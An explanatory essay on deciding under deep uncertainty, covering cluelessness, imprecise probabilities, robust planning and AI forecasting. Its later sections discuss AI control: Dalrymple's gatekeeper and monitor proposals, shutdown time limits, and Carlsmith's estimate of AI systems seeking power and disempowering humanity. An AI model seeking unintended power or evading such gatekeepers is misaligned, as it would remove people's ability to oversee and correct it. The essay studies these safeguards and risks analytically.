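In *Cluelessness*, Greaves asks whether our ignorance of the distant future prevents us from choosing actions by their consequences. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive. Everything those children do is a consequence of helping her. Greaves argues that such effects neither fade nor cancel out. If each one adds or subtracts a fixed amount at random, the size of their total typically grows with the square root of their number. Over the long run, helping is about as likely to make the world worse as better.

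Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it harmless. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. If we give both stories the same probability, these effects cancel in expectation, so we can compare the two actions by their foreseeable effects even though the outcomes are very uncertain.

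This argument relies on the principle that symmetrical possibilities are equally probable, which can lead to contradictions, as it did with hazards and expected lifetimes. Greaves replies that some restricted version of the principle must be right, because the statistics of medical trials also depend on it. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects the distinction between simple and complex cases and argues that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

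In complex cases, we have reasons to expect one option's unforeseeable effects to be much better, different reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Charity evaluators usually count the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. But saving children also affects population size, both directly and by changing how many children parents decide to have. A larger population might strain resources or speed up innovation. These opposing arguments rest on different considerations, so we have no justification for treating them as equally strong.

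Mogensen builds on this to argue that someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. A wish costs about $7,500 on average. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated in 2018 that the malaria charity spends between $757 and $3,197 to achieve something as good as preventing a young child's death. On these figures alone, the malaria charity is clearly better.

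But the long-run effects may outweigh these benefits. Mogensen cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that reducing the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. On that estimate, raising the risk by one part in 10¹⁶ would cancel the benefit of saving one life. Mogensen thinks our evidence cannot rule out an increase that small. If so, some distribution in a reasonable credal set favours Make-A-Wish, and maximality permits either donation. Mogensen expects the same result for many other comparisons, including those involving projects meant to improve the distant future, because nobody can observe whether these projects achieve their aims.

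Mogensen admits he cannot prove a reasonable credal set must be this wide, and he is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities are correct. His argument also depends on effects on extinction risk mattering for a very long time. If later events would soon erase the difference, as in Tarsney's model with a high rate of nullifying events, those effects matter much less and the children saved now count for more.

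E-admissibility might be stricter. If bednets do harm by increasing the population, a family planning charity would probably do more good than Make-A-Wish. If every distribution has some option that does better than Make-A-Wish, then Make-A-Wish, like the footpath, is never the best option, and E-admissibility rules it out. Mogensen doubts that we know of enough alternatives whose own side effects are well understood.

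### Mild sweetening

When maximality doesn't rank two options, they are not necessarily equally good, because a small improvement to one, which would break a tie, may leave them unranked. Suppose a donor adds 1 to the value of the trust's research station, whatever happens to the species. The station's expected value now ranges from 9 to 79, and maximality still doesn't rank it against the gene bank. Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening. The donor would have to add more than 84 to make the station better under every distribution.

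Small pieces of evidence also have a limited effect. If a finding is 1.2 times as probable when the species survives as when it does not, the range for survival moves from 0.08–0.78 to 0.09–0.81. Learning this updates every distribution but still gives the forecaster no ranking. The whole range would lie above one half only if the finding were more than 11.5 times as probable when the species survives as when it does not. The extra signatures in DiGiovanni's example also fail to produce a ranking.

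In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni concludes that even successful research may not help someone choose between plans. Whether a plan helps or harms may depend on several unknowns, only some of which research can settle. If the others could still reverse the answer, the choice remains open. In the island example, by contrast, a study of the ratio between the two hazards could settle the choice even if both remained unknown.

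Greaves also distinguishes unranked options from equal ones. Buridan's ass starves between two equally good piles of hay, but most people would just pick one. Choosing between charities in a complex case feels worse than choosing between equal piles. Greaves thinks maximality fails to explain this discomfort, because it permits every option. She tentatively prefers to say that it is indeterminate which options are permissible. But she points out that people choose careers and decide whether to have children under similar conditions without being especially troubled. The discomfort may therefore be a poor guide to what is rational.

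### Is maximality too permissive?

Critics object that maximality uses only the extremes of a credal set. In the trust's choice, all the verdicts would be the same if the set contained only its lowest and highest survival probabilities, 0.08 and 0.78. The rule ignores any judgment that middling probabilities are more plausible than extreme ones. A defender replies in *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?* that this is an objection to imprecise beliefs themselves. It amounts to Carr's argument for weighting the probabilities and averaging them.

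The vague boundaries of credal sets are a more serious problem. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* argues that these boundaries can make verdicts depend on whether someone arbitrarily included or excluded an outlier. In the trust's case, maximality forbids the viewing platform because the survival probability is at most 0.78. If the lowest hazard were 0.004, that limit would rise to 0.82 and the rule would allow the platform. The policy that cuts the hazard by a tenth doesn't have this problem, because it helps at any hazard above zero. One can therefore test a verdict by moving the boundaries slightly, and should put little weight on it if it changes.

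Others defend acting on a best guess even about the distant future. They argue that people eat sandwiches without being able to list everything that might follow. They also argue that forecasting problems form a continuum, from dice to next year's politics to events centuries away, with no obvious point at which estimates become worthless. If inexact evidence is good enough for next year's politics, they see no reason to ignore weaker evidence about later centuries.

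DiGiovanni answers that maximality gives ordinary advice about ordinary goals. For example, using the pavement is safer than wandering blindly into a road under every plausible distribution. The rule permits so much only when the goal is to improve total welfare over all of time, and DiGiovanni attributes the lack of guidance to the ambition of that goal rather than to the rule.

This diagnosis seems right. The sandwich and the charities differ mainly in whether the unknown consequences could plausibly reverse the choice, and less in how many there are. But the diagnosis offers little help to people who have only the ambitious goal. DiGiovanni suggests that others can choose among the permitted options on different grounds, such as a duty to oppose present atrocities or a rule against causing harm. Anyone who accepts such reasons can prefer the malaria charity because it saves children now,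 without claiming to know its effects in a thousand years.

### Plans that are good enough

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, recommend a different aim called robust satisficing, which means deciding what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest range of circumstances. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, developed a planning method that often uses this idea. One of their studies simulated climate policies in 1,611 possible futures to find out when subsidies for new technology would be a useful addition to a carbon tax.

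In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) consider what could justify the rule. They think maximality, E-admissibility and maximin all give single distributions too much influence. Under E-admissibility, for example, one distribution can make an option permissible even if the option would be disastrous under all the others. Robust satisficing instead depends on the share of distributions under which an option does well enough.

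That share is hard to measure. Suppose the trust regards an expected value of 40 as good enough. The station meets this standard if the survival probability is at least 0.4, and the gene bank meets it if the probability is at most 0.6. If every hazard between 0.005 and 0.05 counts equally, the gene bank is good enough for 89% of them and the station for only 29%. If every expected lifetime between 20 and 200 steps counts equally, the gene bank is good enough for 44% and the station for 81%. The trust would therefore choose the gene bank under the first weighting and the station under the second, although its beliefs and standard are the same.

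Mogensen and Thorstad recognize that such a measure looks like a probability distribution over probabilities, which would give a single probability. They suggest that if no distribution in the credal set is the true one, weights on the distributions need not be probabilities of anything. They are not sure how persuasive this is, and it doesn't help the trust. If the species has one fixed but unknown hazard, exactly one of the candidates is true, and the weights function as a prior.

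Robust satisficing has an advantage over a similar rule that picks the option that is best under the largest share of distributions. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the distributions to voters. Suppose 60% favour a climate policy that combines taxes and subsidies, and 40% favour taxes alone. If planners divide the combined policy into two versions with different subsidies, its supporters may split 30–30, and taxes alone would win. Robust satisficing avoids this because it lets each voter approve every acceptable option.

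The advantage requires a fixed standard for "good enough". Lempert and colleagues often define "good enough" as low regret, which depends on the available options, so adding an option can change the choice, as it did under minimax regret. Mogensen and Thorstad also think a fixed standard suits catastrophes better, since an uninhabitable planet would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it. But they point out that nobody has observed the long-run results of choosing this way, so the case for the rule has to rest mainly on whether its principles seem right.

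### The value of waiting

A planner who cannot rank two plans may want to delay the decision. Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), in *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty*, study a firm that owns a patent and can either build a factory now or wait. The factory would have no other use. The firm follows the maximin rule.

In a numerical example of their two-period version, the factory costs 100 and earns 30 in the first period if the firm builds it at once. In the second period it earns 150 in a boom or 50 in a slump, each with a probability of one half. There is no interest. Building now gives an expected profit of 30 − 100 + 100 = 30. If the firm waits, it builds only in a boom, which gives an expected profit of 0.5 × 50 = 25.

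| Situation | Build now | Wait and see | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom has probability 0.5 | 30 | 25 | build |
| More risk: second-period earnings are 170 or 30 | 30 | 35 | wait |
| More Knightian uncertainty: boom has probability 0.3 to 0.7 | 10 | 15 | wait |

Both changes lead the firm to wait, but for different reasons. More risk makes waiting more valuable, because the firm gains from better booms and can avoid worse slumps. More Knightian uncertainty makes both choices less valuable, but it reduces the value of building now by more, because a firm that builds now is exposed to the unknown odds in both booms and slumps. The value of owning the patent therefore rises from 30 to 35 with more risk and falls to 15 with more Knightian uncertainty.

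Nishimura and Ozaki prove a similar result in continuous time, using Chen and Epstein's κ-ignorance to model uncertainty about the drift of profits. For a firm with a discount rate of 8% a year and profits that grow by 2% a year on average with a volatility of 20%, their formulas imply building once yearly profit reaches 12% of the factory's cost. If the growth rate could be anything from 0% to 4%, the firm should wait until profit reaches about 13%.

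This result depends on the decision rule and the kind of investment. Under maximality, the firm in the third row may either build or wait, since building is better if the probability of a boom is above 0.4. In other models, where an investment pays a fixed lump sum, uncertainty about the odds makes a cautious investor act sooner, because taking the money ends the exposure to that uncertainty.

Waiting also has value here only because the firm will see whether there is a boom before it decides. If the firm had to decide in the second period without knowing, it would gain nothing by waiting in any of the three situations, and it should build at once. A planner who expects no informative observations therefore lacks this reason to delay, and delay can do harm if the system might meanwhile enter a state it can never leave, as in the earlier example with two permanent outcomes.

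## How does an agent that must guarantee its results plan many steps ahead?

A planner who follows the maximin rule has to find the plan with the highest guaranteed value. Over a long horizon there are too many plans to check one by one, but the backward calculation used for the treaty also works here if it includes rewards and a choice of action at every step.

### The robust Bellman equation

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the value of a state is the reward for the best action there plus the expected value of the next state. This relationship is the Bellman equation. The robust version uses the lowest expected value over a credal set:

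V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × min over q of Σ q(s′)V(s′) ].

- V(s) is the highest total reward, in expectation, that the planner can guarantee from state s.
- r(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s.
- γ is the discount factor, a number below 1.
- The sum is the expected value of the next state s′ under a distribution q. The minimum covers every q in the credal set for state s and action a, so this part is the lower transition operator applied to V.
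- The maximum selects the action with the best guaranteed total.

Since V appears on both sides of the equation, the planner starts with a guess, such as 0 for every state, and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Starting from 0, n rounds give the guaranteed value of the best n-step plan. Each round multiplies the error by at most γ, so the values approach the equation's only solution.

*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) traces this method to 2005 papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui. They showed that it finds the best policy efficiently if the credal sets are rectangular, meaning that the transition probabilities for each state-action pair can be chosen separately. The equation also works for costs, as in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (2026), where the planner chooses actions to minimize the maximum cost over the possible transition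 probabilities.

With a discount factor of γ, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), often called the effective horizon. For γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps. Grand-Clément notes that the work most algorithms need grows in proportion to the effective horizon, so planning further ahead is harder.

### Doubt works like impatience

In a contamination model, the lowest expected value of the next state is (1 − ε) times the best model's expected value plus ε times the value of the worst state. Suppose rewards are never negative and the system can enter an absorbing state that earns nothing, such as a machine that has broken beyond repair. The worst state is then worth 0, and the equation becomes

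V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ(1 − ε) Σ p(s′)V(s′) ],

where p is the best model's distribution. This is the ordinary Bellman equation with a discount factor of γ(1 − ε) instead of γ. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the discount factor falls to 0.9801 and the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50. The planner behaves as if the machine had an extra 1% chance of breaking down for good at every step, although nobody has claimed that it does.

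This can change which plan is best. Suppose the machine can start work at once and earn 1 per step, or spend 50 steps on an upgrade and then earn 2 per step. If the planner fully trusts the model, starting at once is worth 100 and upgrading first is worth 121. With ε = 0.01, the guaranteed value is 50 for starting at once and 37 for upgrading first, so the planner skips the upgrade. The longest upgrade worth making falls from 68 steps to 34.

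| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon, ε = 0 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 91 | 50 | 9 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 500 | 91 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 909 | 99 | 10 |

The planner's effective horizon stays below 1/ε, where ε is its doubt about each step, no matter how patient it is. A planner that cares about the next 10,000 steps but has a 1% doubt about each of them plans only about 100 steps ahead.

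The horizon is shorter because the model is uncertain, not because the future matters less. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) therefore recommends keeping the original discount factor when setting safety thresholds and when testing the finished policy.

*Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) shows that the planner's choices change in the same way even without a worthless state. If ε is the same for every state and action, the policy with the best worst-case value is the best ordinary policy for the discount factor γ(1 − ε). The unknown part of the transition could lead to the worst state after any action, so it adds the same amount to the value of every action and doesn't affect the choice between them.

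According to the paper, this suggests that contamination models have limited uses. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends them for systems exposed to random disturbances or attacks, and a single ε makes sense if these are equally likely whatever the planner does. But people often understand some actions better than others. If γ is 0.99, and ε is 0.001 for a familiar action and 0.01 for a new one, their effective horizons are 91 and 50 steps. The new action must therefore earn 81% more per step before a maximin planner will adopt it permanently.

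### How guarantees wear out

Some planners mainly want to guarantee that nothing terrible happens. Suppose a proof shows that a system's probability of failing at each step is at most one in a million, whatever has happened before. Then the probability of no failure in n steps is at least (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

| Steps | Highest probability of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 0.095 |
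| 1,000,000 | 0.63 |
| 5,000,000 | 0.993 |

A system that takes one step per second reaches a million steps in less than twelve days. To keep the probability of failure below 1% over that time, it would have to limit the probability of failure at each step to about one in a hundred million.

These figures are upper bounds, and the true probability of failure might be zero. After five million steps, the guarantee is compatible with anything from no risk to almost certain failure. The forecast for a species likewise ends in total ignorance if its hazard might be zero.

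The bound would be even weaker if the guarantee did not hold "whatever has happened before". A system that is certain to fail at one of its first million steps, with each step equally likely, has only a one-in-a-million chance of failing at any particular step when judged from the start.

Repairs can stop the decay if failures are reversible because, as with the treaty, the ability to go back keeps the uncertainty from building up. If a failed system returns to normal with a probability of at least 0.01 per step, the probability that it is in a failed state never exceeds about 0.0001 on any date, however distant.

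A doubt that applies only once does not compound. Suppose a proof shows that a program never fails as long as its hardware works as modelled, and the lower probability that the hardware works as modelled for the whole run is 0.99. The probability of failure is then at most 0.01, however long the run is. If there were instead a separate doubt of 0.01 at every step, the probability of failure could be as high as 0.63 after 100 steps.

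### Checking AI systems against many world models

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by David Dalrymple (davidad), proposes a way to obtain such guarantees for very capable AI systems. People and AI tools would build a formal model of the relevant parts of the world, detailed enough to be useful but still understandable to humans. The model would use credal sets where its builders could not justify single probabilities. Stakeholders would specify which outcomes to avoid. Developers would then train a policy on the model, and an automatic checker would have to prove bounds on how well the policy meets the specifications.

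According to a comment below the proposal, the set of models must be wide enough that if an AI system plans something harmful, at least one model reveals the harm and the plan fails the check. But the set can't contain every conceivable disaster, or no useful policy could pass. Compounding implies that this balance is harder to find over long horizons. Once the upper probability of disaster is high under every policy, the checker has to reject good and bad policies alike.

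Comparing policies directly may help. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) gives the example of a specification that limits the probability of an AI controller harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. The comparison resolves the unknowns the same way in both cases. Like the earlier comparison of conservation policies, this fails if the system's choice can affect the unknown dynamics themselves.

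The original proposal also included time limits, after which a system's reward would become negative, giving it a reason to shut down. The top-level policy might run for decades while delegating tasks to systems with very short limits. Kolly and Segerie's 2023 explanation, *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, gives the examples of a week for the top-level policy and a minute for a narrow task.

They and Dalrymple justify the limits mainly as a way to avoid locking in one outcome and to let people start again if they are unhappy with the results. Kolly and Segerie also report that Dalrymple was optimistic about finding safety rules that would suffice for a few weeks, but they thought that relying on partial rules for decades could be risky. Their worry is about incomplete rules, whereas the growth of a credal set would remain a problem even if the rules were perfect.

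The mathematics gives another reason for time limits. If people learn the system's state between tasks, these regular observations keep the range of possible states narrow, as in the very persistent system. Time limits alone do not reduce the risk of irreversible failure. A thousand tasks of a thousand steps each allow the same 63% chance of failure as one task of a million steps, unless people use the breaks to make the next task safer or to stop.

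Kolly and Segerie had doubts about whether the plan was feasible. They knew of no earlier simulation that used such sets of models, and existing methods for checking trained policies worked only in simple environments. They also expected the approach to be so expensive that the major AI laboratories would have to agree to stop building larger models for a year or more.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

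In March 2024, Dalrymple marked the original proposal as largely outdated. By then he had set out a successor, the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research. The programme's central idea was a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would allow another system to act only within limits proven safe.

The proofs would show that if a condition holds at one time, the probability of some outcome at a later time lies within a certain range. The backward calculation gives ranges of this kind. *Programme Discussion Report* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes "imprecise reachability probabilities" as the most critical feature of the systems to be modelled. These are ranges for the probability that a system reaches a given state, such as extinction or one of two permanent states.

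The 2024 thesis aimed for guarantees over a finite horizon in a specific field, such as balancing an electricity grid, preferably in applications that are predictable in principle and not too sensitive to their starting conditions. While a system ran, monitors would compare incoming data with the model, and a more cautious backup policy would take over if the checker could no longer verify the main one. This monitoring supplies the informative observations that a long forecast lacks. The thesis presents it as a way to detect errors in the model, but it would also keep ranges from growing between one check and the next.

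ARIA changed the programme when AI progressed faster than expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI systems would probably soon have many of the abilities that the programme had intended to develop in specialized systems. He later became a technical adviser, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists Nora Ammann as the new director.

In the revised *Safeguarded AI* thesis of May 2026, Ammann moves £18 million from training specialized AI systems to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It still aims to support both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and lists moving from probabilistic to imprecise models as one way to expand what people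 can verify.

Ammann argues for starting with cybersecurity because the threat is urgent and the work could advance verification. The choice also favours problems in which guarantees last longer. A proof that a program never enters a forbidden state holds for any number of steps, as long as its assumptions stay true. A guarantee about an epidemic or a power grid usually must allow for new uncertainty at every step.

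### Infra-Bayesianism

Dalrymple called his original world model "infra-Bayesian", after a theory of learning and decision-making that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020. The theory addresses a problem with Bayesian learning, whose strongest guarantees assume that one of the learner's hypotheses is true. An AI system is part of the world it tries to model, and that world contains other systems at least as complicated, so no hypothesis it can compute will describe everything exactly. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) treats this problem as central to advanced AI.

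An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. In the simplest case, it is a credal set, which is a convex set of probability distributions, and the agent values each policy by its lowest expected value over that set. If the agent has several hypotheses, it can give them ordinary prior weights and choose the policy with the highest weighted average of these lowest values.

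This makes the agent less pessimistic than one that always prepares for the worst imaginable world. Suppose it gives weight 0.95 to the hypothesis that the world behaves normally and 0.05 to the hypothesis that anything could happen. Under the second hypothesis, the worst case is worth 0 whatever the agent does. A policy worth 0.8 in the normal world therefore scores 0.76, and one worth 0.6 scores 0.57. The hypothesis of total ignorance lowers both scores by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect which policy the agent chooses. The same happens at each step of a contamination model with a single ε.

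A dangerous hypothesis still affects the agent's choice if the agent can do something about it. Suppose the normal hypothesis has weight 0.95 and the dangerous one has weight 0.05. A precaution lowers the agent's value by 0.01 in the normal world, but raises its guaranteed value in the dangerous world from 0 to at least 0.5. The agent takes the precaution because the weighted loss is 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, while the weighted gain is at least 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. If the agent instead put both hypotheses into one credal set without weights, every policy without the precaution would have a worst-case value of 0, and the agent could not choose between those policies.

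Infra-Bayesianism also has its own rule for learning from observations. In the sensor example, a maximin forecaster gives up a fair one-dollar bet after either report and accepts a certain loss of 50 cents. An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this by keeping track of the value that each distribution assigned to the report that did not arrive.

Suppose the sensor reports that the treaty is in force. If the sensor's accuracy is only 0.1, the bet has an expected value of −80 cents after this report. Under the same distribution, it would have been worth 80 cents after the opposite report, so the plan of always betting is still worth 0. A plan of accepting the certain loss after this report but betting after the other could be worth as little as −65 cents. The agent therefore keeps betting, as planned. To be consistent in this way, it must judge its options partly by what would have happened if it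 had observed something else.

The theory also covers decisions with many steps. *crisp supra decision processes* studies Markov decision processes with credal sets for their transitions, using the conservation of Sumatran tigers as an introductory toy problem. It gives an algorithm for finite horizons and proves that, for infinite horizons with discounting, some optimal policy depends only on the present state. Infra-Bayesian credal sets spread as quickly as any others, so an agent that uses them faces the same trade-off as any other maximin planner between how much uncertainty it allows for and how far ahead it plans.

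### A first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian learning agent and tested it on problems whose state never changes. Most of these were bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options called "arms" and receives a reward. When they gave the agent no Knightian uncertainty, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as it should.

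In another test, each arm's probability of reward could change every round, but it always stayed between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Some Bayesian agents earned less in the worst case, but only because the researchers gave them priors concentrated on a single extreme possibility. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

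The agent also faced a version of Newcomb's problem, in which it could take one box or both. One box always contained $1, while the other contained $10 only if an imperfect predictor expected the agent to leave the $1 behind. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. It correctly took only the second box whenever the predictor was right more than 55% of the time.

In the most informative test, one arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent did not know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm was also a trap that sometimes caused a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm paid more, but had Knightian uncertainty about whether the world was risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always chose the arm with the highest expected reward. Regret is how much less expected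 reward an agent gets than one that knows the true world.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.65 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does much better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior. Compared with a Bayesian agent whose prior is correct, it does no better in risky worlds and much worse in safe ones. Its median regret of 39.6 in mostly safe worlds equals the loss from choosing the worse arm 99 times.

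Even an inaccurate prior could have prevented most of the catastrophes. The reported regrets imply that in a risky world, each pull of the trapped arm had a 1% chance of causing the loss of 1,000, which is an average loss of 10 per pull. A Bayesian agent that had found the better-paying arm would therefore avoid it if the agent put the probability of a risky world above about 4%. The test shows that worst-case planning protects against extreme overconfidence, but a moderately cautious prior would have given much of the same protection.

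The loss from caution also grows with the horizon. In a safe world, an agent that always chooses the worse arm loses an average of 0.4 per round, or about 400,000 over a million rounds. Aryal and colleagues note that their bounds on regret still grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

Catastrophes accumulate in this test, since 100 pulls with a 1% risk each give a 63% chance of at least one. But every round begins in the same situation, and nothing the agent does changes the choices it faces later. The experiment therefore does not test how Knightian uncertainty about one step carries over to the next. Aryal and colleagues leave multi-step decisions to future work.

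## What follows for forecasts about advanced AI?

Forecasters can check some claims about AI every few months, when a new model takes a test or a company reports its revenue. These results let them soon correct errors in a forecast of next year's capabilities, just as regular news kept the treaty's range narrow. They cannot yet check claims about what would follow superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every task, so those forecasts must cover many steps without any news.

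### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, with what happened.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
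| Length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

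Superforecasters, who have the best records in geopolitical forecasting, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

The especially aggressive scenario *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later revised that estimate to about 75%. Yet the scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

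Many of the misses in the table probably have the same cause, so they are not six independent pieces of evidence. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the new trend and the old one. The faster trend continued, so these forecasts were too low. By the end of 2025 he had corrected this, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

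Suppose an ability doubles every six months or every twelve, and nobody knows which. The two forecasts differ by a factor of 2 after one year and a factor of 32 after five. If feedback works as it should, a year of results is enough to show which forecast is right, because the ability will have either quadrupled or doubled.

Feedback doesn't prevent every surprise, however. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

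Alexander also reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Questions about superintelligence are usually conditional, such as what would happen if it arrived and governments adopted some policy. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions.

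Policymakers also want to know what a policy would cause, which is even harder to forecast. A party might win an election because the economy is already bad, so a bad economy afterwards wouldn't show that its victory did any damage. The Institute is studying such questions with the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. These experiments may show how much accuracy forecasters lose on causal questions, but they cannot show whether anyone understands a world with superintelligence in it.

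### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains why there is little evidence about long forecasts in general. Most arguments for or against their accuracy rely on a few famous successes or failures, and a proper experiment takes at least ten years to give results.

A rare exception is *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), which scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997. Participants had estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and how likely various borders were to change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), measured how well these forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't, on a scale where 1 is perfect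 and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Forecasts | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Accuracy therefore doesn't fall at one fixed rate as the horizon grows. The researchers adopt an explanation from the political scientist Daniel Treisman, who thinks long-range forecasts work where causes are regular. Countries acquire nuclear weapons in a fairly well-understood way, while borders change for many different local reasons.

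The study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only three countries became declared nuclear powers. Specialists gave Iran a 52% chance on average, so their record could easily have looked better or worse if events had gone differently. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. In a very persistent system, the present remains a good guide for a long time. AI capabilities change quickly, and nobody has observed the regularities that would govern a world after superintelligence, so these results give little reason to trust 25-year forecasts of it.

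### Six steps in a row

Arguments about the effects of advanced AI often have several steps, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true. Suppose there are six steps, and a forecaster can say only that each has a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 given the earlier ones. The probability that all six are true is then between 0.6⁶ ≈ 0.05 and 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26.

As steps are added, this range widens to at most 0.30, with three steps, then narrows to 0.07 with twelve, much as the range for the species' survival did. But the ratio between the highest and lowest values keeps growing, from 1.3 with one step to 5.6 with six and 32 with twelve. If the event would be a catastrophe, the ratio matters more than the width, because the expected harm is uncertain by the same factor.

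A Bayesian might get a much narrower answer. If each of the six probabilities is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8, and the errors are independent, the product has a 90% chance of being between about 0.08 and 0.16. The credal set gives a wider range because it includes cases where the forecaster is wrong in the same direction at every step. Todd's misses suggest this is a realistic worry.

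### Carlsmith's argument and its reviewers

The best-known estimate of this kind is now mainly of historical interest. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) estimated the probability that, by 2070, AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power that people did not intend them to have. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. Twelve reviewers, including philosophers and AI researchers, gave their own estimates. The last column below covers eight of them.

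| Step, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Eight reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable AI systems that plan and understand power become feasible | 65% | 25–90% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 50–90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 15–80% |
| Some deployed systems seek power, with serious consequences | 65% | 10–90% |
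| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 20–95% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50–98% |
| All six steps | 5% | 0.4–44% |

Of the other four, three did not give a separate number for every step. The fourth, the philosopher David Thorstad, gave answers that multiply to 0.00002%. At the other extreme, Nate Soares gave an overall probability above 77%.

Multiplying the lowest answers to each question in the last column gives 0.02%, and multiplying the highest gives 54%. This range is wider than 0.4% to 44% because no reviewer gave all the lowest answers or all the highest. It is a rectangular extension, like the one that left out the link between the persistence of treaties and lapses.

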